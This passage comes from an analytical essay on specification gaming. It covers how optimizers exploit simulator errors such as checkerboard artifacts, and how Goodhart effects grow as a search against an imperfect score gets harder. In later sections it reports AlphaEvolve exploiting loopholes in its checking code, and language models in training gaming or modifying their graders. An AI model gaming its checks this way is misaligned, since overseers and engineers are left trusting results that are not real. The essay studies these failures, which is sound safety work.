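| Code Bullet: sliding on crossed legs | None cited | The 2019 video | The video itself |
| OpenAI: hide-and-seek | 2019 report | The same report | Clips with the report |
| Zhang: running robot overflows | 2021 paper | The paper, as cited in *Specification Gaming Examples* | Clip |

The table omits Thompson's circuit because it involved no simulator. Thompson wasn't one of Lehman's coauthors, so their account of the circuit is secondhand, but the spreadsheet cites Thompson's own paper for the claim that the circuit needed a disconnected part.

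The claim that simulator exploits happen depends little on the poorly documented cases. Even if every story in the top half of the table were garbled, the bottom half would still show optimizers gaining from faulty contact physics. But engineers would lose the explanations of how each exploit worked, which are the most useful part of the older cases to them and the part people remember least reliably.

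### The tanks that nobody can find

The details of a story can change when it has no source, as in a well-known example from machine learning. In the usual telling, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. It did very well until someone realized that it had learned to recognize the weather, because the photographs with tanks had been cloudy and the ones without had been sunny. In other versions, the weather is reversed.

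Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, tried to trace this story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. He collected many printed versions, going back to 1992, and related anecdotes from the 1960s. They contradict one another on basic details, such as whose tanks they were and whether the network had learned the weather or the time of day, and almost none gives a source. His best guess is that the story began at a conference in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speculative question about real research on recognizing tanks. If so, people later retold speculation about what a network might have learned as fact.

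Networks do latch onto accidental patterns in their data, and Branwen recommends teaching that lesson with documented examples. Lehman and colleagues' collection contains a good one. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Because food and poison always alternated, the best networks ignored the objects and just switched their answer each time. This case closely resembles the tank story, but it has named experimenters and a published paper.

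Branwen was also one of the main contributors to Krakovna's spreadsheet, which credits him with ten entries. Nine of those link to the web page where he debunks the tank story.

The simulator cases are much better documented than the tank story. They have named witnesses, and nearly all of them come from projects that demonstrably existed. The carbon story is the most like the tank story, but even it was signed by a named scientist. Still, the tank story shows that people can repeat an anecdote often because it is appealing, whether or not it is true. The six physics cases in the spreadsheet that were copied from Lehman and colleagues are therefore no better established for appearing in both places.

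### From collected stories to a rate

Both sets of compilers claim more than that exploits can happen. Krakovna and colleagues write that specification gaming is common and that their list demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem". Lehman and colleagues infer from their many examples that surprise is common in digital evolution. These claims deserve some weight because they partly reflect the experience of people who have watched a great many runs. But the stories themselves can't establish how common such cases are, as simple arithmetic shows.

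A simulator exploit gets into a collection only if several things happen in turn. Let *N* be the number of projects whose researchers the call reached. Let *p* be the share of those projects in which the optimizer exploited a simulator error, *d* the chance that someone detected it, *t* the chance that they told the story when asked, and *c* the chance that the editors chose it. Then

expected number of projects in the collection = *N* × *p* × *d* × *t* × *c*.

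Lehman and colleagues' collection has five such projects. The only factor on the right-hand side with a known value is *c*, the share of submissions that were published. It was 32/90, or about 36%, if the editors accepted simulator stories at the same rate as the rest. The five published projects would then correspond to about 14 submitted ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that the call reached researchers on 10,000 projects and that one in ten of those who noticed an exploit submitted a story. Fourteen submissions would then mean that researchers noticed exploits in about 140 projects. The published collection would look the same whether exploits occurred in 1.4% of projects and researchers caught every one, or occurred in 14% and researchers caught a tenth of them. In the second case, 1,260 teams would have accepted a faulty result without knowing it. If the call reached 1,000 projects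 instead, the 1.4% would become 14%, and if it reached 100,000, it would become 0.14%.

The collections leave out uneventful runs, which could make the problem look worse than it is, but research papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues point out that convention favors reporting the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, so exploits that researchers noticed and fixed often go unpublished. The recorded anecdotes are a poor sample of the exploits researchers noticed, which may themselves be a poor sample of all exploits.

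How people noticed these exploits suggests which ones they would have missed. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and when some scored nearly ten times better than before, he watched them and found tall poles turning somersaults. Researchers testing GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution, suddenly saw many perfect scores and found that one candidate had deleted the files that held the correct answers. The alternating food and poison was discovered because the winning networks had almost no connections. None of these was a physics error, but in each case something looked very unusual before anyone investigated. A simulation that overstated a bracket's strength by 15% would not have stood out in this way, and it would have made a less interesting anecdote.

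Optimizers can also make a hidden error easier to see. Besides the trick with the falling enemy, the *Q\*bert* player found a way to make the platforms blink while it collected points without limit. The game's developers, who had made a different version, hadn't known of the bug after decades of play. The optimizer raised the score from a previous record of about 24,000 to nearly a million, which made the bug obvious. An optimizer that can exploit an error without limit may often expose it this way, but one that only has to meet a fixed target, such as a safety factor of 2, gains nothing by exploiting the error further once it passes.

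Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them. A similar survey about simulator exploits, with a question about how many projects each person had run, would replace the guesses for *N* and *t* with data. It would still measure only the product of *p* and *d*, because nobody can report an exploit they missed.

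## The reply that the simulators were crude and the optimizers naive

Using Sims's twitching swimmers to predict failures in a superhuman AI's designs is an argument by analogy. In both cases, a search keeps whatever scores well in a simulator that has errors the search can reach. But the cases differ in how good the simulator is and how much the optimizer knows. Sceptics dismiss the old cases because of these differences, although each difference could also make the problem worse.

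The sceptical reply rarely has a named author. Krakovna and colleagues describe one version, that simulator bugs are amusing but irrelevant to the real world, only to answer it. On the other side, a forum post, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, stresses that the cases Lehman's team collected show what current agents already do and are not theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence. That description is fair, so applying the cases to superintelligence requires a separate argument.

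### Crude simulators

Sims began with a simple time-stepping rule, the NERO team used a game engine, and Feldt's program let a large force overflow to zero. But engineers who design aircraft parts use programs that have been verified and validated. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification as checking how far a simulation complies with its specifications, and validation as checking how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. For the bracket, engineers would verify that the stress program solves the equations of elasticity correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements on real parts.

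The current American standard for this kind of calculation is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019, reaffirmed 2025). It provides a common language and general guidance, so engineers who follow it still have to decide what to test.

Routine verification would probably have caught several of the old exploits. NASA's handbook on simulations (2026) advises engineers to vary the time step and the mesh until the results stop changing, and to evaluate the effects of overflow and rounding. It also recommends code that catches arithmetic faults and detects inputs outside the range of a lookup table. A shorter time step would have changed the results for Sims's swimmers and Cheney's vibrating robots, and an overflow check would have stopped Feldt's controllers. Routine verification would not have helped with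 Punch's heap of carbon atoms, because the fault was in the physics.

This supports the sceptics on those particular bugs. But NASA warns that a calculation can converge without being accurate. Only validation can establish accuracy, and only within the *domain of validation*, the limited region where the simulation agrees with measurements. Ideally nobody uses the simulation outside that region, but NASA acknowledges that exploration and research projects often do.

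A NASA handbook's example of good validation shows why an optimizer makes validation harder. Engineers needed to predict the current from the International Space Station's solar arrays, which other parts of the station can shade. Their program simplified the station's geometry and mostly ignored reflected light. Its predictions agreed well with flight video and telemetry, and the handbook gives this comparison its highest validation rating. But the comparison covered only one station design, and nobody had chosen that design because it scored well in the program. An optimizer rearranging the arrays to maximize the predicted current might put panels exactly where the simplified geometry misses a shadow.

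Newer simulators aren't always more reliable. Engineers increasingly use machine-learned surrogates, which are fast approximations trained to imitate a slower simulation. NASA's handbook warns that tuning a surrogate can overfit it to the validation data, making it accurate on those cases but inaccurate on others. It recommends holding back some of the data to test the tuning. This helps with cases similar to those in the data, but an optimizer may search among cases that are not.

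### Checkerboards in professional tools

A case from structural engineering is a better test of the sceptical reply, because the error was in a standard method. In *topology optimization*, an engineer marks out a space, divides it into small cells, and specifies the loads and the amount of material. The optimizer decides which cells to fill, usually to minimize *compliance*, a measure of how much the part gives under load. Sigmund and Petersson (1998) note in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* that the method was already used on many industrial problems.

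Their survey also covers a persistent fault in which optimizers filled regions of a part with alternating solid and empty cells, like a checkerboard. The solid cells touch only at their corners. A real part made this way would have almost no stiffness, because a single point of contact has no area to carry a force.

The usual finite element for this work is a square with a node at each corner. The program calculates how the nodes move and interpolates the movement between them with a simple rule. Two solid squares that touch at a corner share a node, so force passes between them in the simulation as if they were properly joined. The interpolation rule is also too simple to represent the intense local stretching around a real corner.

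The size of the error is easy to calculate for heat conduction, which follows similar equations. *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (Pimanov and Oseledets, 2017) used a conductivity of 1 for solid cells and 0.001 for empty cells in its experiments. With those values, the exact conductivity of a fine checkerboard is the geometric mean, √(1 × 0.001), or about 0.032. With one four-node element per cell, the program computes the ordinary average, about 0.5, which is roughly sixteen times too high. The ratio of the computed value to the exact one grows without limit as the conductivity of the empty cells approaches zero.

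A checkerboard also scores higher than sound alternatives. In theory, a half-solid material that conducts equally well in every direction can have at most about 0.33 of the solid's conductivity, but the program gives the checkerboard 0.5. A common method called SIMP adds to this advantage. It allows cells of intermediate density but makes their stiffness proportional to the density raised to a power, often 3, to steer the search toward cells that are fully solid or empty. With a power of 3, a uniform half-dense region gets one-eighth of the full stiffness, while a checkerboard with the same amount of material gets about half.

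Pimanov and Oseledets show that, in a class of problems that includes minimizing compliance, the finite-element error always favors the design:

true compliance = computed compliance + ‖*u* − *u*<sub>h</sub>‖²

Here *u* is the exact solution, *u*<sub>h</sub> is the program's solution, and the last term measures the difference between them as an energy. A square can't be negative, so the computed compliance is never higher than the true one. Physically, this is because the program allows only deformations that its elements can represent, and a part with fewer ways to deform seems stiffer. If the score is compliance with its sign reversed, the simulator error *e*(*x*) equals the squared term. An optimizer can therefore raise its score either by making the part stiffer or by finding a shape that the program models badly.

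Experts at first misread the checkerboards. Sigmund and Petersson recall that people took them for some sort of optimal microstructure. The guess was reasonable, because replacing a few large holes with many small ones generally makes a structure stiffer for the same amount of material. The method dates from 1988. Researchers were proposing ways to suppress the pattern by 1993, and analyses published in 1995 and 1996 traced its apparent stiffness to bad numerical modeling.

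Engineers now have several remedies:

- **Better elements.** Elements with eight or nine nodes can deform more realistically, but they take much more computing time. With SIMP, they prevent checkerboards only if the power is low enough, below 2.29 in one example.
- **Filters.** The optimizer estimates how much the score would change if it added material to each cell. A filter averages that estimate with those of the eight neighboring cells, so the search no longer favors alternation. Sigmund and Petersson call this very efficient, though its basis is heuristic.
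- **Limits on detail.** The engineer can cap the total length of the part's edges or how sharply its density may vary. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) proves that, with suitable restrictions, checkerboards cannot persist as the mesh becomes finer.
- **A penalty for error.** Pimanov and Oseledets add an estimate of the finite-element error to the quantity that the optimizer minimizes. This greatly reduced the estimated error in their tests, but they had no usable constant for turning the estimate into a guaranteed bound.

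Another common response was to smooth the picture of the finished design. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this because it ignores the cause, but they report that many commercial programs did it automatically. A reviewer who saw only the smoothed picture would have missed the most obvious sign of trouble.

The underlying error is still there. *HoneyTop90* (2022) reports that a standard program with square elements still produced checkerboards, on both a coarse and a finer mesh, when its filters were off. Hexagonal cells, which always meet along an edge, produced none. According to *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021), the four-node square remains the most widely used element in the field. Engineers avoid checkerboards mainly because they know to use a filter or another precaution.

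Checkerboards count against the claim that only crude simulators have exploitable errors. Most of these optimizers follow the derivatives of the score, so checkerboards also appeared without millions of blind trials. But the pattern was easy to see, and specialists found the cause and learned to prevent it. A sceptic can reasonably cite this as a case of specialists correcting their tools.

The routine check of refining the mesh and rerunning the search can miss this error, because the search may just produce a finer checkerboard. Engineers need to keep the finished design fixed and divide its cells into smaller elements. The checkerboard's computed compliance then rises toward its true value, which exposes the error. The bracket team could likewise keep the AI's shape fixed, refine the mesh, and see whether the peak stress settles.

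### Naive optimizers

Sceptics also argue that evolutionary algorithms have no understanding of what their users want. Lehman and colleagues themselves write that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. Sims's algorithm couldn't have recognized that a twitching swimmer was useless. A capable AI might notice that a checkerboard has no real connections and reject it, as a good engineer would.

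But an AI that can avoid an exploit won't necessarily do so. If it knows that simulations using four-node square elements overestimate the stiffness of checkerboard patterns, it can filter the patterns out or put them where they raise the score most. Which it does depends on its goals and training.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers only care how well an algorithm achieves its given objective, finding a loophole is a good sign. A system developed under that standard has no particular reason to keep to what the designer intended. They ask whether researchers can build agents that correct false assumptions instead of exploiting them, and leave the question open.

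AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is evidence against the idea that only ignorant optimizers exploit errors. Its language models rewrite programs, and an evolutionary loop keeps the versions that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited faults in how mathematical problems were set up. Some of these faults arose because the checking program tested a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere. For example, if a program checks that a function is positive at a thousand points, a function that dips below zero only between them will pass. This kind of error is similar to a numerical artifact in a physics simulator.

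*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes another project, in which AlphaEvolve searched for formulas to rank the stages of a geometric procedure. The data accidentally included signals of how far the procedure had gone, such as a count of certain objects created so far. In the first few runs, the system used these signals to get good scores without measuring the geometry that the mathematicians cared about. The mathematicians limited the opportunities for this by keeping the simulation and scoring code fixed and letting the system change only the formula.

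*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, calls such behavior a frequent failure. One user said the system had defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. The study suggests that exploits can be especially ingenious because a language model writes the code. The developers had added an AI critic that looked for common loopholes before each search. It was good at finding them, but new ones still commonly appeared during the search.

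These reports show that an optimizer's knowledge doesn't reliably prevent exploits. They don't show that the language models knew they were exploiting loopholes, because the evolutionary loop would also have kept an exploit found by chance. They also don't give a rate of exploits per project, which we would need for a comparison with older optimizers.

The loop also limits how much a model's good judgment can help. Suppose a language model avoids a certain exploit in 99 of every 100 proposals. In a search of 500 proposals, about five will contain it. If those five score higher than all the sound designs, the loop will select one of them unless something other than the score can rule them out. The model itself might do that if it reviews its best candidates before submitting one and understands what is wrong with them.

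Even a capable reviewer may not recognize that a result comes from a numerical error. The people who took checkerboards for an optimal microstructure knew a great deal about structures and had a plausible theory to explain the pattern. An AI with more knowledge may spot the numerical cause of such a pattern sooner, but it may also be better at inventing a plausible explanation for a design that doesn't work.

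### Whether the task or the exploit is easier

Lehman and colleagues observe that it is often simpler for evolution to exploit a loophole than to do what the researchers wanted. This suggests that exploits depend on the optimizer's ability relative to the difficulty of the task, so they can't be predicted from the simulator's crudeness or the optimizer's strength alone.

A simple model makes the point. Suppose each proposal has probability *h* of being a sound design that passes and probability *q* of being an exploit that passes, and that the optimizer stops at the first pass. Then

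probability that the accepted design is an exploit = *q* / (*q* + *h*).

The following numbers are invented.

| Optimizer and task | *h* | *q* | Accepted designs that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak optimizer, ordinary task | 0.001 | 0.004 | 80% |
| Strong optimizer, ordinary task | 0.2 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Strong optimizer, task near its limit | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 99.5% |

The strong optimizer is five times as likely as the weak one to propose an exploit, yet on the ordinary task its accepted designs are much safer. On the very hard task its accepted designs are less safe than the weak one's, because it hardly ever finds a sound design. Sceptics and worriers could both be right if the sceptics are thinking of ordinary brackets and the worriers are thinking of machines that no human could design.

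Research on training language models gives this some support. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews work on automatic graders that sometimes accept wrong answers. In one set of arithmetic tasks, training with a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced the model's first-try accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the grader wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much the trigger improved the model's chance of reward and how often the model used it before training.

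This result fits the relative-ease argument, because a model that already answers most questions correctly has little to gain from a trick that works half the time. *Checking the Checkers* also describes training in which a model could modify its grader. Early attempts failed and the model went back to the task, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when reward for honest work was scarce. These were language tasks with graders, and a physics simulator's errors may be harder to find, but advantage and reach should matter there too.

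If the engineer asks for a bracket 10% lighter than the old one, there may be many sound designs, but if she asks for one 60% lighter when no real shape can save more than 40%, every design that passes must be an exploit. A known physical limit would reveal the problem, as with Feldt's brakes. But people would most want a superhuman designer for novel machines, whose physical limits are often unknown.

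### The real world has no simulator bugs

Krakovna and colleagues answer this objection by saying that the fault lies in a false assumption the agent can exploit. Their answer also applies outside simulators. They imagine an AI that directs traffic, whose designers assume that the routing system has no software bugs or security holes. A sufficiently clever agent might find one. They expect such false assumptions to become more likely as tasks get too complex to consider in full.

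NASA notes that every simplification in a model carries the assumption that it doesn't significantly affect the intended use. Leaving out the local stretching around a corner is usually harmless for an ordinary solid part, but not for a checkerboard. The search can therefore make a reasonable assumption false by producing an unusual design.

The objection has more force for an agent that learns and works in the real world than for a design that people accept after a simulation. In the traffic example, the security hole exists in the real world, so exploiting it works. The bracket relies on a bug that exists only in the simulator, so it breaks in the real world. The real world's lack of simulator bugs, which the objection relies on, is therefore what makes simulation-only checks dangerous.

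This answer shows that simulator exploits are relevant to designs that someone will build, but not that they are frequent. The traffic example is hypothetical, and experiments are needed to find out how often an optimizer reaches a false assumption that matters.

### Results that would favor each side

The two sides should expect different results if someone varies one thing at a time:

| Test | Result that would support the sceptics | Result that would support the worry |
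|---|---|---|
| Run the same optimizer on a crude simulator and on a verified and validated one | Harmful exploits almost disappear on the better simulator | Exploits remain, and reviewers find them harder to spot |
| Give a capable optimizer a description of the simulator's known errors | It reports or avoids them | Its designs use them more often |
| Replace a weak optimizer with a stronger one on the same task | A smaller share of passing designs are exploits | A larger share are exploits |
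| Build the designs that pass, alongside conventional designs with the same simulated safety margin | Both groups fail about equally often | The optimized designs fail more often |

Experimenters should repeat the third test at several levels of difficulty. If relative ease is what matters, the stronger optimizer will produce a smaller share of exploits on easy tasks and a larger share on tasks near its limit. A test at only one level could therefore seem to support either side, depending on the level chosen.

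## What theory says about searching harder against an imperfect simulator

In mathematical models of selection, a stronger optimizer can be either safer or more dangerous, depending on the assumptions about the simulator's errors. The simplest model, with random and well-behaved errors, is fairly reassuring.

### The optimizer's curse

The best simulated score tends to be too high, even if the simulator has no bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for people who choose between projects by their estimated value. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who always picks the project with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by that much on average. With ten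 projects, the average overestimate rises to 1.54.

The effect doesn't depend on a particular distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which carries over to simulators. Let *x*\* be the design with the highest simulated score and *x*° the design that is really best. Then

*s*(*x*\*) − *r*(*x*\*) ≥ *s*(*x*\*) − *r*(*x*°) ≥ *s*(*x*°) − *r*(*x*°).

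The first step holds because no design is really better than *x*°, and the second because no design scores higher than *x*\*. Which design is really best does not depend on the simulator's errors, so the right-hand side averages zero if the simulator is unbiased. The left-hand side, the overstatement of the chosen design, must then average zero or more.

Real differences between the options weaken the optimizer's curse because the option that is truly best is chosen more often. Smith and Winkler's original figures exaggerated this benefit because of a simulation error. For three projects spaced one standard deviation apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54.

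For a search over many designs, suppose that true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the simulator adds an unrelated normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Scores then have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, of which quality supplies 80%. With normal distributions, the same split applies to any individual score. A design that scores *s* has an expected quality of 0.8*s* and an expected error of 0.2*s*. If the optimizer tries *n* designs at random and keeps the highest scorer, the averages are:

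| Designs tried | Score of the winner | Its true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.45 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

Between the first row and the last, the overstatement and the true quality both nearly double, so the overstatement stays at 20% of the score. In this model, searching harder always gives a better design, though one that falls further short of its score.

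Whether the harder search is also safer depends on when it stops. Suppose the bracket needs a true quality of 3. If the team accepts the first design that scores 3 or more in the simulator, only about a quarter of accepted designs will be good enough, no matter how many more the optimizer could have tried. If the team instead tests a million designs and takes the top scorer, that design will be good enough more than 99% of the time, because its true quality usually exceeds 3 by a wide margin.

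Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimate sceptically and combining it with prior expectations, which here means multiplying the score by 0.8. The team then needs a score of 3.75 for an expected quality of 3, or about 4.67 to be 95% sure of reaching 3. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of overoptimization to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". But Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from. Calculating the 0.8 requires knowing how widely quality and error vary among the designs the optimizer tries, and perhaps nobody knows that for brackets unlike any that people have built.

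Searching harder doesn't enlarge errors that all the designs share. If the program overstates the alloy's strength, every bracket made of that alloy gets a similar boost and the ranking hardly changes, though the team still has to worry about the boost itself. If half of the error variance in the example were common to all designs, selection would act only on the other half, and the overstatement at *n* = 100 would drop from 0.56 to about 0.30. A wider design space probably increases the overstatement, since very different shapes are less likely to share the same errors.

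The scores also become less useful for choosing among the top designs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that, with normal distributions, the correlation between score and quality among designs above a threshold falls toward zero as the threshold rises. In the example, the correlation is 0.89 over all designs but only about 0.35 among those that score above 5.4. They call this outcome benign because quality keeps rising anyway. The weaker correlation still gives the bracket team a reason to build several of the top designs instead of relying on the program's ranking.

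### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring result depends on large errors being extremely rare. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, an error above 5 is about 80 million times less likely than one above 4. An extra unit of score is therefore much more likely to come partly from true quality than from error alone, which is why the winners are good designs.

Now suppose that one design in a thousand triggers a bug. The bug adds at least 1 to the score and adds more than *t* with probability 1/*t*², regardless of the design's quality. The other designs keep their normal errors. A bug worth more than 5 is only about 1.6 times less likely than one worth more than 4, so a very high score no longer needs any quality behind it. Approximate results are:

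| Designs tried | Chance that the winner relies on the bug | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | about 50% | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.1 |

More search improves the chosen design at first, but then makes it worse. With a million tries, the chosen design is hardly better than one picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Their subject is the reward models that score a language model's answers during training, but one of their theorems is simply about selecting whatever scores above a threshold. It assumes that:

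- quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite mean;
- error is *subexponential*, which roughly means that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of the two is nearly always responsible for it by itself;
- as *t* grows, the chance that quality exceeds *t* shrinks faster than the chance that error does, by a factor that grows faster than *t* itself.

Under these conditions, as the threshold rises, the expected quality of the designs above it falls back to the average over all designs. A companion theorem shows that expected quality instead rises without limit if quality has no upper limit and, as *t* grows, the chance of an error above *t* + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above *t*. Normally distributed errors satisfy the second condition.

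Real designs have physical limits. If the errors are normally distributed, the search still pushes quality toward the limit, but once quality reaches it, every further gain in score is error. The constant 20% share is therefore too optimistic for a design near the best that physics allows.

Whether a simulator's errors have a heavy tail depends on how it goes wrong. The explicit Euler method from Sims's swimmers can produce one. In the earlier illustration, a frictionless part swinging at frequency *w* multiplied its energy by roughly exp(0.1*w*²) over the trial. If the frequencies of randomly mutated parts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 radians per second, about 2.4% of the parts gain a factor of more than 100, about 0.14% gain more than 10,000, and about 0.009% gain more than a million. Each hundredfold increase in false energy is only about sixteen times rarer,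 even though extreme frequencies are very rare. The checkerboard error is bounded, because the program assigns a half-solid pattern no more than about half of the solid's conductivity.

An optimizer that exploits such an error without limit usually makes it obvious, as the *Q\*bert* player did. In the bug example, the best of a million designs typically scores about 38, compared with about 5.4 from normal errors alone. But if the team accepts only designs that score at least 5 and rejects anything above 6 as implausible, about four in five of the accepted designs still rely on the bug, because bug-free scores that high are rarer than moderately large bugs.

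Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This result doesn't show whether errors in stress-analysis programs also have light tails. Finding out would require measuring the error on the designs that a search tends to reach, including rare ones, and ordinary validation cases were not chosen for that purpose.

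### Errors related to quality

Both theorems about selection assume that the size of the error is unrelated to the quality of the design. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice for reward models, and there are reasons to doubt it for simulators too. For example, a thin junction can both weaken a bracket and make the program's stress calculation less accurate.

A mild relation changes little. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the expected quality of designs above a high threshold *m* is about

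(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × *m*,

where *a* is the variance of quality, *b* the variance of error and *c* the covariance between them. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, this gives the factor of 0.8 used above. If the simulator flatters good designs more than bad ones, with a correlation of 0.5 between quality and error, the error's share of the score rises from 20% to about 29%. If the correlation is −0.5, the share drops to zero.

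Their result requires quality to vary more than error does. Suppose instead that the error has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.75 with quality, so that the shapes with the most inflated scores are usually the weakest. The factor is then −0.25, so a design that scores 4 has an expected quality of −1. Searching harder lowers expected quality from the start, even though neither quality nor error has a heavy tail.

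Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They trace the difference to the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi complicate this with an example in which error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for the poorest designs. Expected quality then falls to its minimum as the score rises, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing both the tail and which designs get the large errors.

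An unbiased simulator doesn't solve this problem either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for designs with quality between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. The simulator is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet a score above 5 comes from a mediocre design with a lucky error nearly 20,000 times as often as from a design that is really that good. They say the winner's expected quality approaches 0 as the search gets harder, but it approaches 1, because within the noisy band a slightly better design has a slightly better chance of a top score. Their point still holds, since anyone who could measure quality directly would expect to find a design better than 1 in a handful of tries.

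### Leaving the validated region

In the models so far, a stronger optimizer tries more designs from the same population. A stronger optimizer may also be able to try new kinds of designs. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate these cases in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Selecting for an imperfect score always selects partly for noise, which they call the regressional effect and consider unavoidable. In the extremal effect, selection pushes designs into a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. This can happen because the model was simplified using ordinary cases and omits terms that were too small to notice there, or because different physics applies in the new region.

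A compressed wall in the bracket can show how sudden the change is. A thick wall fails when the stress exceeds what the alloy can bear, at a load proportional to the wall's thickness. A thin wall buckles first, at a load proportional to the cube of its thickness. Suppose the two loads are equal at 2 millimeters, and the program calculates stress but not buckling. Above 2 millimeters, it predicts the failure load correctly. At 1 millimeter, it predicts half the 2-millimeter load, but the wall buckles at one eighth of that load, so the program overstates the strength by a factor of 4. At half a millimeter, the factor is 16.

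An engineer who validated this program on walls of 3 to 10 millimeters would find no error, so a Bayesian correction based on those tests would leave the scores unchanged. But an optimizer rewarded for low weight would choose the thin walls. *Embedded Agency* compares the two effects to interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that the extremal one is harder to anticipate because the behavior changes sharply.

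This failure can happen without more tries. An optimizer that tests ten designs without a minimum thickness can do worse than one that tests a million designs with the minimum in place. The engineers can prevent the failure by keeping the minimum, but they then give up any sound design that is thinner.

### A bound that holds for every design

There is also a case in which no optimizer can do much harm, however strong it is. Suppose someone can guarantee that the simulator error is at most *ε* in either direction for every admissible design, meaning every design that the rules allow the optimizer to submit. Let *x*\* again be the design with the highest score and *x*° the design that is really best. Then

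*r*(*x*\*) ≥ *s*(*x*\*) − *ε* ≥ *s*(*x*°) − *ε* ≥ *r*(*x*°) − 2*ε*.

The first and last steps use the guarantee, and the middle step uses the fact that *x*\* has the highest score. So the chosen design is within 2*ε* of the best possible one. If the program's safety factors are never off by more than 0.2, the bracket it ranks first has a real safety factor within 0.4 of the best achievable. The worst case occurs when the program understates the best design's safety factor by 0.2 and overstates a rival's by 0.2.

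A check that only accepts or rejects designs needs a limit on how far the simulator overstates safety, but not on how far it understates it. If the simulator never overstates a safety factor by more than 0.2 and the bracket needs 2, the team can demand a simulated factor of 2.2, and every design that passes will be sound. This holds however many designs the team tries and however the errors are distributed within that limit. If the simulator's error is at most *ε* in both directions, a design that scores within *δ* of the highest simulated score is within 2*ε* + *δ* of the best design's true performance, so a stronger optimizer improves the guarantee by reducing *δ*.

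The hard part is the word "every", since accuracy on 99.9% of designs offers no such protection.

For some linear problems, such as calculating compliance in linear elasticity, engineers can compute a guaranteed bound on the numerical error for each design. A standard finite-element program never overstates compliance, as Pimanov and Oseledets's formula showed. A second calculation never understates it, because it uses stresses that balance the loads exactly everywhere in the part but need not correspond to any possible deformation. The true value lies between the two results, so the error can't exceed the gap between them. For a checkerboard, any balanced stresses would have to concentrate at the corners or cross the nearly empty cells, so the second result would be far higher than the first and would expose the fault. Engineers can apply this check to whatever design the optimizer submits,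 so they don't have to foresee strange shapes.

These certificates cover less than the bracket team needs. Compliance is a total over the whole part, but the team needs the peak stress at one point, which is harder to bound. At a perfectly sharp inner corner, the linear equations give an infinite stress, so the computed value never converges as the mesh is refined. Problems with impacts, turbulence or permanent deformation rarely have bounds tight enough to use. Most importantly, the certificate bounds only the numerical artifact, so it would be the same even if the alloy's strength was wrong or the program ignored buckling. Bounding those errors requires validation and a physical argument for extending the measurements to other designs.

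### How much a second simulator exposes

If no bound is available, the team can run the winner on an independent simulator. The value of this check depends on how similar the two programs' errors are. Suppose their errors have equal variance and a correlation of *ρ*, that both are normal and unrelated to quality, and that the search used only the first program. An error of *e* in the first program then implies an expected error of *ρe* in the second. On average,

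score on the second program = true quality + *ρ* × overstatement.

The second program therefore repeats a fraction *ρ* of the overstatement and exposes the remaining 1 − *ρ* as a drop in the score. For the best of a million designs in the first example, which scores 5.44 and has a true quality of 4.35:

| Correlation of the errors | Expected score on the second program | Drop the team sees | Overstatement still hidden |
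|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.57 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 5.33 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

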